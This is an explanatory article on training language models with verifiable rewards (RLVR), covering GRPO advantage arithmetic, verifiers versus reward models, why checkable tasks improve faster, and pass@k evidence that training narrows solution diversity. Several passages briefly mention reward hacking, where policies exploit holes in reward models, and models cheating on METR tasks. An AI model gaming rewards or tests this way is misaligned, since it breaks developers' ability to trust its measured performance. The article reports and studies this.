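# Uneven capabilities from training AI on verifiable rewards

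## How training on verifiable rewards works

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a method of training language models on tasks whose results a program can check. The model attempts a mathematics problem with a known answer, or writes code that has to pass a set of tests. The program scores each attempt, and the training procedure then makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Most large developers adopted the method in 2025, and much of the later progress in mathematics and programming came from it. The method cannot be applied directly to tasks such as writing a letter of condolence, because a program cannot check whether the tone is right. Researchers have therefore asked whether it leaves models strong at tasks that are easy to check and weaker at others.

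### One training step

In pretraining, a language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text, mostly from the web. Developers usually then fine-tune it on example prompts with good responses, and RLVR generally comes after that. The base model is the model before RLVR.

Reinforcement learning treats the model as a policy, written πθ, where θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers. Given a prompt x, the policy assigns a probability πθ(y | x) to every possible response y. A verifier, the program that does the checking, returns a reward R(x, y), commonly 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. Training looks for the θ that maximises the expected reward, which Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues (2026), in *Apriel-Reasoner*, write as

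J(θ) = E[R(x, y)], with x drawn from the training prompts and y from πθ(· | x).

With rewards of 0 and 1, the expected reward is the model's success rate on the training prompts. The formula does not include performance on other tasks or any quality of a response that the reward R does not measure.

Nobody can compute that average over all possible responses, so the trainer estimates it from samples. *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on training with human feedback, uses the example of finding the sum of all prime numbers below 20. The trainer draws several complete attempts, called rollouts, from the policy. They differ because the model picks each token at random according to its probabilities. The verifier extracts the final answer from each rollout and compares it with the correct answer, 77. The trainer then changes θ slightly to make the better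 rollouts more probable and the worse ones less probable, and moves on to new prompts.

How much better or worse a rollout did than the average it is compared with is its advantage. The most common way to compute it is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For a group of G rollouts on the same prompt, with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

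Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

The older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second model, typically about as large as the first, to predict how well a response will score. GRPO uses the group's average score instead, so it doesn't need the second model.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, about −0.58. The update pushes up the probability of the two correct rollouts with a weight of 1.73 and pushes down the six wrong ones with a weight of 0.58. Had only one attempt succeeded, its advantage would have been +2.65. (The figures depend a little on how one computes the standard deviation, a point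 in *OR Else* (2026). Dividing by seven rather than eight under the square root gives +1.62 and −0.54 in the example.)

Every token in a rollout receives the same advantage, so if a rollout takes a wrong turn and later corrects it, the update reinforces both the wrong turn and the correction (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2025, *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*). Most versions of this training also clip the update, which limits how far one step can move a token's probability, and many penalize the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself.

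If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so the numerator and the standard deviation are both zero and the formula is undefined. Implementations set every advantage in such a group to zero, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) does, so the model learns nothing from the prompt. If the model solves a prompt with probability p, a group of G attempts has a pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ chance of being all successes or all failures. For a group of eight, that chance is under 1% if the model solves the problem half the time, and 66% if it solves it one time in twenty.

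Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, estimated how many prompts would give no signal because the answers in a group were all right or all wrong. They used Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded solve rates. At a group size of eight, 44% of the prompts would give no signal. Raising the group size to 64 still leaves 17%, and 11.2% of the problems were either never solved or always solved in the 64 recorded attempts. The solve rates all come from one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, so the shares would differ for another model, and they also change during training. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reports that the number of prompts with all-correct groups kept rising during a run. Its solution is to sample extra prompts and discard those whose answers are all right or all wrong. Adding this step last, on top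 of several other changes, raised the model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 42 to 50. But discarding prompts only leaves more computation for those that do give a signal, and *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) states that selection can do no more than that.

For the mixed groups, Bay and Yearick prove that the size of the whole update is proportional to the standard deviation. The standard deviation peaks at 0.5 when the group splits evenly, and is 0.433 for two correct out of eight and 0.331 for one out of eight. So the lone success has a large advantage of 2.65, but the overall update is weaker. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division by the standard deviation, which makes the update proportional to the square of the standard deviation. Other things being equal, a problem solved once in eight attempts produces an update 66% as large as an evenly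 split one under GRPO, but only 44% as large under Dr. GRPO. In a simulation with 6,000 one-parameter toy prompts, the hardest quarter reached a mean solve rate of 0.99 under GRPO and 0.88 under Dr. GRPO. These figures can't be assumed to apply to language models, but they show that a detail of the arithmetic can determine which problems a model learns first.

### Verifiers and reward models

Before RLVR, developers mostly used reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which response they will prefer. Developers then train the policy to produce responses that the reward model scores more highly. Lambert's example of a prompt that needs a reward model is a request to explain opportunity cost. Many different explanations would be acceptable, and scoring one means judging its clarity,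 completeness and helpfulness.

The two methods otherwise have a lot in common. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), which gave RLVR its name, describes RLVR as the existing human-feedback objective with a verification function in place of the reward model. GRPO works with either kind of score, and *DeepSeekMath* used it with a learned scoring model on 64 answers per question.

Developers have good reasons to prefer a verifier to a learned reward model where one is available. A verifier gives the same score every time and uses almost no compute, whereas a reward model is an approximation in which, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) puts it, "the policy can find the holes". Raising the measured reward without doing the intended task is called reward hacking, and it can happen with verifiers too. The developers of the coding model Mellum 2 worried that a reward model's noise "could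 dominate the gradient signal", according to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026). Lambert and colleagues got noisier results when they added a reward model's scores to the verifier's than when they used the verifier alone.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, gives the clearest early account of what each kind of reward does. The researchers trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero from a pretrained model using only GRPO, on mathematics, code and logic, with 16 rollouts per question and rewards only for correct answers and the required format. Over 10,400 steps, its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It also mixed Chinese and English within a single answer, and its performance in writing and open-domain question answering was limited, which the researchers attributed to the narrow focus of the training.

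To build the released model, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek added fine-tuning on other kinds of data and a second stage of reinforcement learning in which reward models scored general requests. The helpfulness reward model learned from 66,000 pairs of responses judged by another DeepSeek model instead of people. The second stage ran for 1,700 steps, but the researchers used the preference-based rewards only for the last 400, because training on them for longer could lead to reward hacking. Hard-to-check requests were therefore part of less than a quarter of that stage, even though the model was meant to be good at everything.

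The selection of training tasks is also biased toward work that can be checked. The working rule in *What Broke & Why* is to make a task verifiable whenever possible, and most of the book's own tasks were chosen partly because they could be verified. A developer who follows that rule will have a training set full of checkable tasks before training begins.

### From two domains to a standard stage

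Developers were rewarding language models for correct answers before the method was called RLVR. Lambert traces it to projects of 2022 and 2023 such as STaR, which trained models on their own successful chains of reasoning. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first widely successful model to use the approach. Tülu 3 followed in November, using about 30,000 prompts that covered only mathematics and instructions with checkable constraints. In January 2025, DeepSeek-R1 publicly showed how much the method could achieve. By December 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy was calling RLVR "the de facto new major stage" of training (quoted in Willison, 2025). He explained that RLVR gave so much capability per dollar that developers spent computing power on it that they had first meant for pretraining, and that most of the year's progress came from longer RLVR runs.

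Pardinas and colleagues (2026) describe training on verifiable rewards as "an integral stage" of teaching models to reason, and list several families of open models that use it across multiple domains. Their own 15-billion-parameter model, Apriel-Reasoner, is a useful example because they published the full training recipe.

| Domain | Training prompts | What the verifier checks | Target share of rollouts |
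|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | about 129,000 | The final answer matches the reference | 40% |
| Code | about 24,000 | The program passes its test cases | 25% |
| Logic puzzles | about 12,000 | A program specific to the type of puzzle | 15% |
| Instruction following | about 95,000 | The fraction of stated constraints the response meets | 10% |
| Function calling | about 4,000 | The right function name and valid arguments | 10% |

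Pardinas and colleagues chose this mixture because, of the several they tried, it did best on held-out problems from the same five sources. This was a sensible way to choose, but it would not have detected harm to the model's prose.

Since then developers have extended the method to agentic tasks, in which the model takes a series of actions and sees their results. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) contrasts human-feedback training, where an episode usually ends after one response, with training agents that act over many steps on partial information. In agentic tasks, the verifier checks the results of the agent's actions. The *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes training on software repair, web search and tool use across more than 150 simulated domains, with rewards based on what the code does when run or on the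 final state of the environment. The recipe in *InfiX-V1* (November 2026) combines mathematics, logic, instruction following and code with separate runs on command-line, software-engineering and general agent tasks. For some software repairs, it gives partial credit at first, provided the model breaks nothing that already worked, and later switches to all-or-nothing rewards. Because the range of checkable tasks has grown considerably since Tülu 3, any claim about what RLVR leaves out should specify the date it applies to.

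### Three meanings of "uneven"

A model's capability profile is how well it performs on each kind of task. People who call a profile uneven may mean that the model is worse at one task than at another, that it is improving more slowly at that task, or that it is getting worse at it. People often confuse these claims, but any one of them can be true when the others are false.

Lambert and colleagues tested the smaller Tülu 3 model, which has 8 billion parameters, just before and just after its RLVR stage. Its score rose from 84.3 to 87.6 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 42.0 to 43.7 on the harder competition problems of MATH. On HumanEval, a programming test outside the RLVR training, it scored 83.9 both times. Its average on six safety tests fell from 87.2 to 85.5. The final MATH score was still far below the safety average, even though MATH had improved and safety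 had declined. The gap between GSM8K and HumanEval widened because the GSM8K score rose while the HumanEval score stayed the same.

None of these differences is large. Comparing scores across tests means little without a common reference such as human performance, because test writers decide how hard each test is. A slow gain may only mean that the model had little room to improve. The 70-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 stayed at 93.5 on GSM8K, and Lambert and colleagues suspect that it was already near the ceiling. A drop of 1.7 points in one run could be chance, though the larger model's safety average also fell, by 0.7. Lambert and colleagues also used scores on MATH and on a test of instruction following, both of which RLVR had targeted, to choose which checkpoint of the 8B model to release. Part of the unevenness in the results may come from that choice rather than from the RLVR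 updates.

The same difficulty arises on a much larger scale with any finished model. Its profile reflects not only RLVR but also its pretraining text, its fine-tuning examples, the tasks its developers thought worth paying for and the tests they tracked. The question is how much of the unevenness RLVR causes, and how, since the cause of a gap affects whether it will last. If an ability lags only because nobody has yet built a verifier for it, the gap should narrow as developers build more of them, but a gap that comes from the way the updates work could persist even on tasks that a program checks perfectly.

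## Which tasks give a usable training signal

The best-known explanation for uneven capabilities is that models improve most at tasks whose results a program can check. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (July 2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed a law that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Checking a solution is often much less work than finding one. A sudoku, for example, takes a long time to solve but is quick to check. But checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can invent a diet in a sentence, but it would take years to find out whether it improves people's health.

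Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has solved them. But he also points out that a benchmark that is hard to check would be unlikely to become popular. The record of solved benchmarks therefore contains too few hard-to-check tasks to show that AI does worse on them.

Karpathy made a similar argument in *Verifiability* in November 2025. In the 1980s, he argued, the jobs most exposed to computers were those that a programmer could reduce to fixed rules, such as typing and bookkeeping. The jobs most exposed to AI are those a model can practise, because an automatic process can reward each attempt. In his account, AI improves quickly at mathematics, code and anything resembling a puzzle with a right answer, possibly surpassing the best human experts. It improves more slowly at creative and strategic work and at tasks that combine knowledge of the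 world with context and common sense, where progress has to come from imitating examples or from skills that happen to carry over from other training.

Ryan Greenblatt made a narrower claim in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. It concerns software engineering (SWE) tasks that are easy and cheap to verify and need no ideas beyond those already on the internet. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reports a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that the model completes half the time. Greenblatt estimated that the time horizon on his category of tasks was about 20 times as long as on METR's test suite. He had expected it to be about four times as long.

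As of 1 March 2026, Greenblatt put the horizon on these tasks at between a month and several years, and much lower for anyone who needs a 90% success rate. He based the estimate on his own trials and a few demonstrations by others, such as a C compiler that Claude wrote almost entirely by itself. In his trials, he gave his agents two software projects that he thought might take people 3 to 30 years of labour. They completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, though the code was of low quality. He kept the details of the projects private, so nobody can repeat the trials, and his wide ranges show that the numbers are rough.

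Greenblatt thinks that when a task is easy to check, developers can train on it, and a model doing it can write its own tests and keep fixing its work until they pass, so it can usually recover from a bad decision along the way. In his view, performance drops a lot when the model can't easily check its own work, even if the developer still can. The further drop when the developer can't check it either is smaller. If he is right, much of the advantage of checkable tasks comes from the model checking its work as it goes, and RLVR explains only part of it. A commenter on his post suggested that the very long horizons are also due to these projects being easy to split among a large team whose members know little about the whole.

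### What makes a task checkable

"Verifiable" covers several properties, and a task can have some without the others. Wei lists an agreed standard of success, a check that takes seconds, the ability to check many solutions at once, little noise, and scores that rank solutions by quality. Karpathy adds that the model must be able to restart the task and attempt it many times. The table compares four kinds of work on these properties and combines the two about checking speed. The entries for contracts and research are rough judgements.

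| Property | Mathematics with a known answer | Code with tests | Drafting a contract | Choosing a research direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed standard | Yes | Yes for what the program does, less so for its design | Lawyers agree on gross errors but differ on how much risk to accept | Experts often disagree, sometimes for years |
| Fast, cheap check | Under a second | Usually seconds or minutes | An hour or more of a lawyer's time | Months or years of research |
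| Little noise | Yes, if the recorded answer is right | Depends on what the tests cover | Reviewers vary, and most contracts never face a dispute | Luck and execution affect the outcome |
| Partial credit | Rarely | Share of tests passed, or running speed | Share of required terms present | Hard to say how close a failed idea came |
| Repeatable attempts | Yes | Yes, in a fresh copy of the environment | New drafts are cheap, but nobody can rerun the negotiation | Proposals are cheap, but following each one up is expensive |

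*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) proves that no deterministic verifier can be accurate every time where people disagree about the right answer. If two qualified lawyers disagree about a clause, for example, any verdict contradicts at least one of them. An imperfect verifier can still be useful, because a program that agreed with most lawyers most of the time could tell a competent contract from a terrible one.

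How quickly an answer can be checked often depends on work done in advance. Wei notes that a competition problem is trivial to mark with an answer key, and that thorough test cases remove the need for a tedious reading of the code. Competition organisers and programmers had been writing answer keys and tests for decades before anyone trained a language model on them. Some of the head start in mathematics and code therefore comes from this earlier work, and other fields could in principle do the same.

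A fast check can still be wrong. *UI-Mate* (2026), which describes training models to operate graphical interfaces, requires at least that a verifier return 0 on the starting state and 1 on a known completed state. A verifier that passes this test could still fail to match the instruction, so a second stage looks for such faults and repairs them. Even code, which people cite as the model of a checkable task, is hard to check in part. The usual problem is that the tests cover only some of what people want. Karpathy (2026), in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, complained that models write code that works but is bloated, repetitive and brittle. He suspects that training includes no reward for elegance, or not a good enough one.

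Partial credit matters because many attempts are partly right. A response may meet some of a user's requirements and miss others, and *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) calls a pass/fail score too coarse for such cases. Many scientific goals are also matters of degree, and *K2-Horizon* (2026) gives examples such as making a program for a graphics chip run faster and making a material more conductive. Wei suggests averaging pass/fail results over many examples to get a continuous score. That works for measuring a model, but it doesn't rank two failed attempts at the same problem, and a training step needs such a ranking.

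The ability to try again is easy to overlook because retrying takes almost no effort in software. *RLVE* (2025) describes environments in which one program generates problems, another checks the answers, and a number sets the difficulty. In a sorting task, for example, a higher number produces a longer list. These environments can supply a practically unlimited number of problems. Nobody can retry a choice of research direction this way, since that would mean sending a field back ten years, choosing a different direction and seeing what happened.

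### Checkability or laboratory effort

Models may be good at mathematics and code because programs can check the results, or because laboratories have put enormous effort into those subjects. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, when OpenAI applied reinforcement learning to GPT-4o to produce o1, the model improved most in verifiable domains. Either explanation would predict this if those were also the domains OpenAI trained on most.

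By April 2026 Karpathy had revised his view to a combination of "verifiable" and "labs care". His examples are better evidence for the second factor than for the first. Models were well known for miscounting the letters in "strawberry", although a one-line program can check the count. Chess play improved a great deal between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which Karpathy attributes to OpenAI adding a large amount of chess data to the pretraining text. Chess was equally easy to check before and after, so checkability can't explain the improvement. Karpathy (2026) also wrote that expected revenue determines what labs include in reinforcement learning, though he was still not fully satisfied with this account.

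The same problem affects measurements of progress. *How to game the METR plot* finds from METR's published task descriptions that most tasks that take people 1.5 to 3.5 hours are cybersecurity challenges or machine-learning engineering. OpenAI has openly targeted these skills. A developer who knows which tasks are in the set can commission similar training data, and the resulting rise in the time horizon would partly reflect that choice.

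Effort can also produce large gains where checking is imperfect. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon trained an open model with 106 billion parameters. In the stage devoted to following instructions, programs checked some requirements and a judge model checked the rest. The model's score on Multi-challenge, a test of instructions spread over a conversation, rose from 31.1 to 55.8. In an earlier stage on mathematics, science and puzzles, programs did all the checking. The score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, rose from 68.2 to 73.5, while scores on two years of the AIME mathematics competition fell slightly, within the range of chance. The AIME scores were already about 90, leaving little room to rise, and the comparison doesn't prove that a judge model gives a better training signal than a program. But these results would be surprising if checkability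 alone determined how much a model improves.

The effects of checkability and laboratory effort are hard to separate, partly because laboratories put effort into checkable tasks, which they know how to train on. Separating them would require both easily checked tasks with no commercial value and hard-to-check tasks on which laboratories have spent heavily. Karpathy believes that many checkable tasks have stayed out of training because they are not valuable enough. He also thinks developers could make almost anything verifiable to some extent, for instance by having a panel of models judge a piece of writing. If he is right, some of today's gaps in capability result from laboratories' choices about what to fund.

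### The difficulty window

A problem gives a training signal only if the model succeeds at some attempts and fails at others. If every attempt gets the same score, all the advantages are zero, even if the check is perfect. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* puts the ideal success rate at 50%. One explanation is that a pass/fail result carries the most information, one bit, when both outcomes are equally likely. If the model succeeds one time in twenty, the average result carries only 0.29 bits, because most results are failures that were already expected.

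Long tasks give less training signal per unit of computation, even when a program can check the outcome perfectly, unless the developer can also score the intermediate steps. An attempt at a task at the limit of current abilities may take more than a million tokens, but a pass/fail score provides at most one bit of information. The Initiative estimates that such training yields roughly a millionth as much information per unit of computation as pretraining.

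Because of the difficulty window, developers filter training problems by success rate. For mathematics, science and puzzles, Chang and colleagues first removed every problem on which another strong model, GPT-OSS-120B, earned no reward. They then removed problems that their own model never solved or solved more than 80% of the time. During training, they sampled four times as many prompts as they needed, with 16 attempts at each, and kept only those solved at least once but no more than 80% of the time. They describe this filtering, together with the check against the other model, as the most important choice in that stage.

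For code, they instead made four trial attempts at each problem, dropping it if all four succeeded but keeping it if all four failed. This makes sense because four attempts are too few to tell a hard problem from an impossible one. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a 92% chance of failing all four trials, but a 73% chance of succeeding at least once in the 64 attempts it made at each problem in training.

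The range of problems that give a usable signal shifts as the model improves. Chang and colleagues report that problems the model had not solved before kept becoming usable during the run, without anyone scheduling them. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* offers a theory of this process, supported by experiments on synthetic tasks. According to the theory, when the training problems cover a smooth range of difficulty, learning the easier ones makes slightly harder ones solvable, and progress is steady. When there is a large gap in difficulty, training can stall for a long time before it suddenly advances. If the theory holds for large models, a subject needs a smooth range of problems as well as a good verifier. Mathematics has problems with known answers at every level from primary school to the olympiads, and few other subjects have such a complete range.

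A problem that no model solves may be broken, or it may be what a developer wants for training the next generation. *K2-Horizon* reports that when agents wrongly appeared to fail all four attempts at a task, the most common cause was a mistake shared by the reference solution and the verifier. Because the two agreed, the verifier passed the usual test, but it then rejected every correct answer. Other failures were real, as on one materials-science task where agents divided by 1,000 in a unit conversion on all four attempts when they should have multiplied. To tell the cases apart, the developers had to substitute the expected answer back into the original problem. Dropping every problem that a second model can't solve takes much less work, but it also discards valid problems that neither model can solve.

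### Two tests of the claim

If checkability explains which tasks AI is good at, it should help predict a model's results task by task. To test this on METR's tasks, one researcher had GPT-5.4 enter each task's environment and label the task on about 25 properties, most of them yes-or-no. The properties included whether an agent could easily check its own score, whether it could improve the score in small steps, whether the task called for new ideas, and whether it resembled the tasks that developers train on.

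The researcher then looked for tasks that were unexpectedly easy or hard for AI. METR's method predicts a model's success rate on a task from the time a person needs to complete it. The researcher subtracted the predicted rate from the actual one and averaged the difference over two OpenAI models (GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex) and two Anthropic models (Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6). A positive difference means that, on average, the models succeeded more often than predicted.

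Almost none of the properties tested predicted the difference. The researcher had named three in advance as the most promising, including a version of Greenblatt's category that was not limited to software. Their effects were small and uncertain, and one was in the opposite direction from what was expected. In a wider set of properties, only whether an agent could solve the task by combining approaches it already knew reached statistical significance, and only barely, on one of three measures.

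The researcher still believes that AI is much stronger at some kinds of task than at others, and gave several reasons for caution. The most important is that every task in the set was a software task that a program could grade, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Because the tasks varied so little in checkability, its effect would be hard to detect. The marking was also imperfect. Yes-or-no answers hide differences of degree, some definitions were vague, and GPT-5.4 had no access to model solutions that might have shown how much original thought a task needed. The estimates of human time are also uncertain, and a model that cheated scored zero even on tasks it could have solved honestly.

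A program could grade all of these tasks, so the analysis provides very little evidence about the training signal. The tasks differed in whether the agent could check its own work along the way, which is where Greenblatt expected the largest difference. The null result therefore counts somewhat more against his explanation than against Wei's, but it is weak evidence against either because the uncertainty was wide enough to hide a real effect. After reading many transcripts, the researcher guesses that models do best on tasks close to their training and on tasks where they can improve a solution step by step.

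A second researcher tested whether a task that looks uncheckable can be made checkable. The researcher asked 12 OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, to reproduce a 2018 experiment on debate between AI systems, giving each model three attempts. In that experiment, a small neural network, the judge, learns to recognise a handwritten digit from only six pixels. Two players then take turns revealing pixels to the judge, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. Each player chooses its moves by searching ahead through the game. The researcher listed 14 requirements for a correct reproduction and counted how many each attempt met.

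On a pass/fail score, almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed, and then the ability seemed to appear all at once. But the number of requirements met rose steadily from GPT-3.5 onward, starting about three years earlier. GPT-3.5 set up the digit recogniser correctly but made mistakes elsewhere. GPT-4 Turbo filled the difficult parts with placeholders. One of o1's three attempts was the first to include a real search and debate. The code from GPT-4.1 and o3 looked mostly correct but had subtle errors, such as a missing minus sign that turned the two opponents into partners. From GPT-5 on, most attempts largely succeeded, including all three by GPT-5.6.

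The researcher concludes that this task would have looked unsuitable for RLVR in 2023, because models' attempts were too poor for a verifier to find much difference between them. Once models began to produce partial solutions, the same 14 requirements could separate better attempts from worse ones. This is another example of the difficulty window, and it shows that whether a task seems "unverifiable" depends partly on how capable current models are. People who judge a model only by whether its work is good enough to use may also miss years of improvement.

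One task with three attempts per model is a small sample. The experiment also involved no training, so it doesn't show that a model would have learned from the 14 requirements. The later models' pretraining text may also have included more discussion of the 2018 experiment. The researcher could write the list only because the original team had already published its method. Nobody has such a list for a new research direction, and better attempts by the model would not produce one.

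## How updates favour solutions the model already finds

RLVR mostly strengthens the correct solutions a model already produces often, even when a problem gives a usable signal and the verifier never makes a mistake. A model can therefore become more reliable at mathematics while losing some of its rarer ways of solving problems. Researchers disagree about how much ability models lose this way, and about whether RLVR adds abilities at all or only makes existing ones reliable.

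### Why common solutions gain most

A language model computes a raw score, called a logit, for each option it could choose next, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Yao and colleagues derived how much one training step changes each logit on average. If option v has probability π(v) and advantage A(v), and η is the learning rate, the expected change in its logit z(v) is

E[Δz(v)] = η π(v) [(1 − π(v)) A(v) − Σ π(u) A(u)], with the sum over all other options u.

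If the advantage is the reward minus the mean reward, the advantages weighted by their probabilities add up to zero, and the formula shortens to

E[Δz(v)] = η π(v) A(v).

An option's logit moves in proportion to its current probability because the trainer can only reinforce what the policy samples. An option with a probability of 0.01 appears in about one rollout in a hundred.

Suppose a model has three ways of answering a problem: a common correct method (probability 0.30), a rare correct method (0.01) and a wrong method (0.69). The mean reward is 0.31, so both correct methods have an advantage of 0.69 and the wrong one has −0.31. The common method's logit rises by 0.207η, 30 times as much as the rare method's, which rises by 0.0069η. The wrong method's logit falls by 0.214η.

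At the start, the rare method accounts for 3.2% of the correct answers. If the rule is applied in many small steps, the rare method's probability first rises from 1% to about 1.1%, as the wrong method becomes less likely, and then falls. It is down to 0.23% by the time the model answers correctly 99% of the time. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, changes the speed of this process but not its path. Real training is noisier, because a group of eight rollouts initially has a 92% chance of not including the rare method.

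The training objective does not reward a model for using more than one correct method. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that every policy that gives only correct answers gets the same maximum score, whether it always uses one method or spreads its answers evenly over many. Once a model always answers correctly, all the advantages are zero, so training does not bring back the lost variety.

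The loss does no harm on this one problem, because the common method works. But the same network handles every problem, so making the common method more likely on one problem can also make it more likely on others, including some that only the rare method would solve. Measuring this effect takes experiments, because the formula covers only a single choice among options whose logits move independently.

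### Success within k attempts

Most of these experiments use a measure called pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With k = 1 this is the ordinary success rate. Researchers average it over all the problems in a benchmark, and a comparison is fair only if both models get the same k. (To reduce noise, they usually draw a larger number of samples, n, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random choice of k of them would include a correct one.)

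The ranking of two models can depend on k. Suppose a base model solves one problem half the time and another 2% of the time. After training, it solves the easier problem 95% of the time and never solves the harder one. The table gives the average over the two problems.

| Attempts allowed (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.475 |
| 4 | 0.508 | 0.500 |
| 16 | 0.638 | 0.500 |
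| 256 | 0.997 | 0.500 |

With one attempt, the trained model scores nearly twice as high as the base model. The base model overtakes it at the fourth attempt, and with 256 attempts the base model almost always solves both problems. Someone who looks only at pass@1 would see a large improvement and miss that the trained model has lost the ability to solve one of the problems.

### Evidence of narrowing

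In April 2025, Yue, Chen and colleagues reported this kind of reversal across many models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. In mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with versions trained by RLVR. The six benchmarks ranged from grade-school problems to the AIME competition, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models solved more problems when given few attempts, but the base models overtook them, usually after tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems with 128 attempts. The pattern was similar in programming and in mathematics problems with images.

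They also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model themselves, on 2,000 olympiad-level problems, and tested it on 821 others from the same collection.

| Training steps | pass@1 (%) | pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, with almost no loss in pass@256. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4 points.

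On Minerva, training also increased both the number of problems the 7-billion-parameter model solved nearly every time and the number it never solved, while fewer problems had low but non-zero success rates. The model's average performance rose, but its performance became more uneven within a single subject.

Yue and colleagues concluded that the abilities of the trained models remain bounded by those of their base models. The lists of solved problems mostly fit this claim. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19, all of them among the 23. In one batch of programming problems, a base model solved 23 and its trained version solved 20, including one that the base model had not solved. On the only two problems they checked, the base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, which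 suggests that it could have produced them itself.

Two further experiments help explain the narrowing. RLVR makes a model's output less random, so the researchers increased the trained model's sampling randomness to match the base model's. This recovered only a little of the loss, so reduced randomness doesn't fully explain the narrowing. They also tested a 7-billion-parameter model trained by distillation, which is fine-tuning on solutions from a stronger model, in this case DeepSeek-R1. It beat its base model at every k. Distillation can introduce solutions that the model would never have sampled, whereas RLVR relies on solutions the model already produces.

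Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* why long training runs lower pass@k when k is large. If a model succeeds in one of eight rollouts, its success rate is probably around 1/8, and at that rate pass@256 is already almost exactly 1. Further training on the problem can't raise pass@256, but it can still make the model lose rare methods that other problems need. In their run on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 mathematics model, the share of training problems that the model solved in at least seven of eight rollouts rose from 16% to 64%. Between the 5th and the 20th pass through the training problems, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

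Yet the same run contains evidence against a strict upper bound. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training. The total fell because the model lost an even larger number of other problems. When the researchers updated the model only on problems with no success in eight rollouts, pass@256 rose above the base model's level on the harder benchmarks. (Ordinary GRPO could not do this, since it gives such groups no advantage. Here every failure counted as −1, so the updates pushed the model away from its failed attempts.)

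Part of this turnover may be chance. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row, so the problem may look impossible in one test and solvable in the next. The intervention is better evidence than the turnover, because pass@256 rose when the intervention changed which problems the model trained on.

### Longer training, checked reasoning and outside help

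Some researchers think that training runs such as those of Yue and colleagues were too short. ProRL, a 2025 project by Liu, Diao and colleagues, trained a model for much longer and periodically reset both the optimizer and the reference copy that limits how far the model can drift. Its developers argued that most earlier runs, often on mathematics alone, had ended after a few hundred steps, before the model had time to explore. According to Yao and colleagues, the longer training let the model reach new kinds of solution over time. ProRL also reported some loss in pass@k.

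Longer training can't be the whole explanation, because the losses grew as training continued in the runs by Yue and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues. Both groups trained repeatedly on a small set of mathematics problems. ProRL's resets or its wider range of tasks may have mattered as much as the length of its training.

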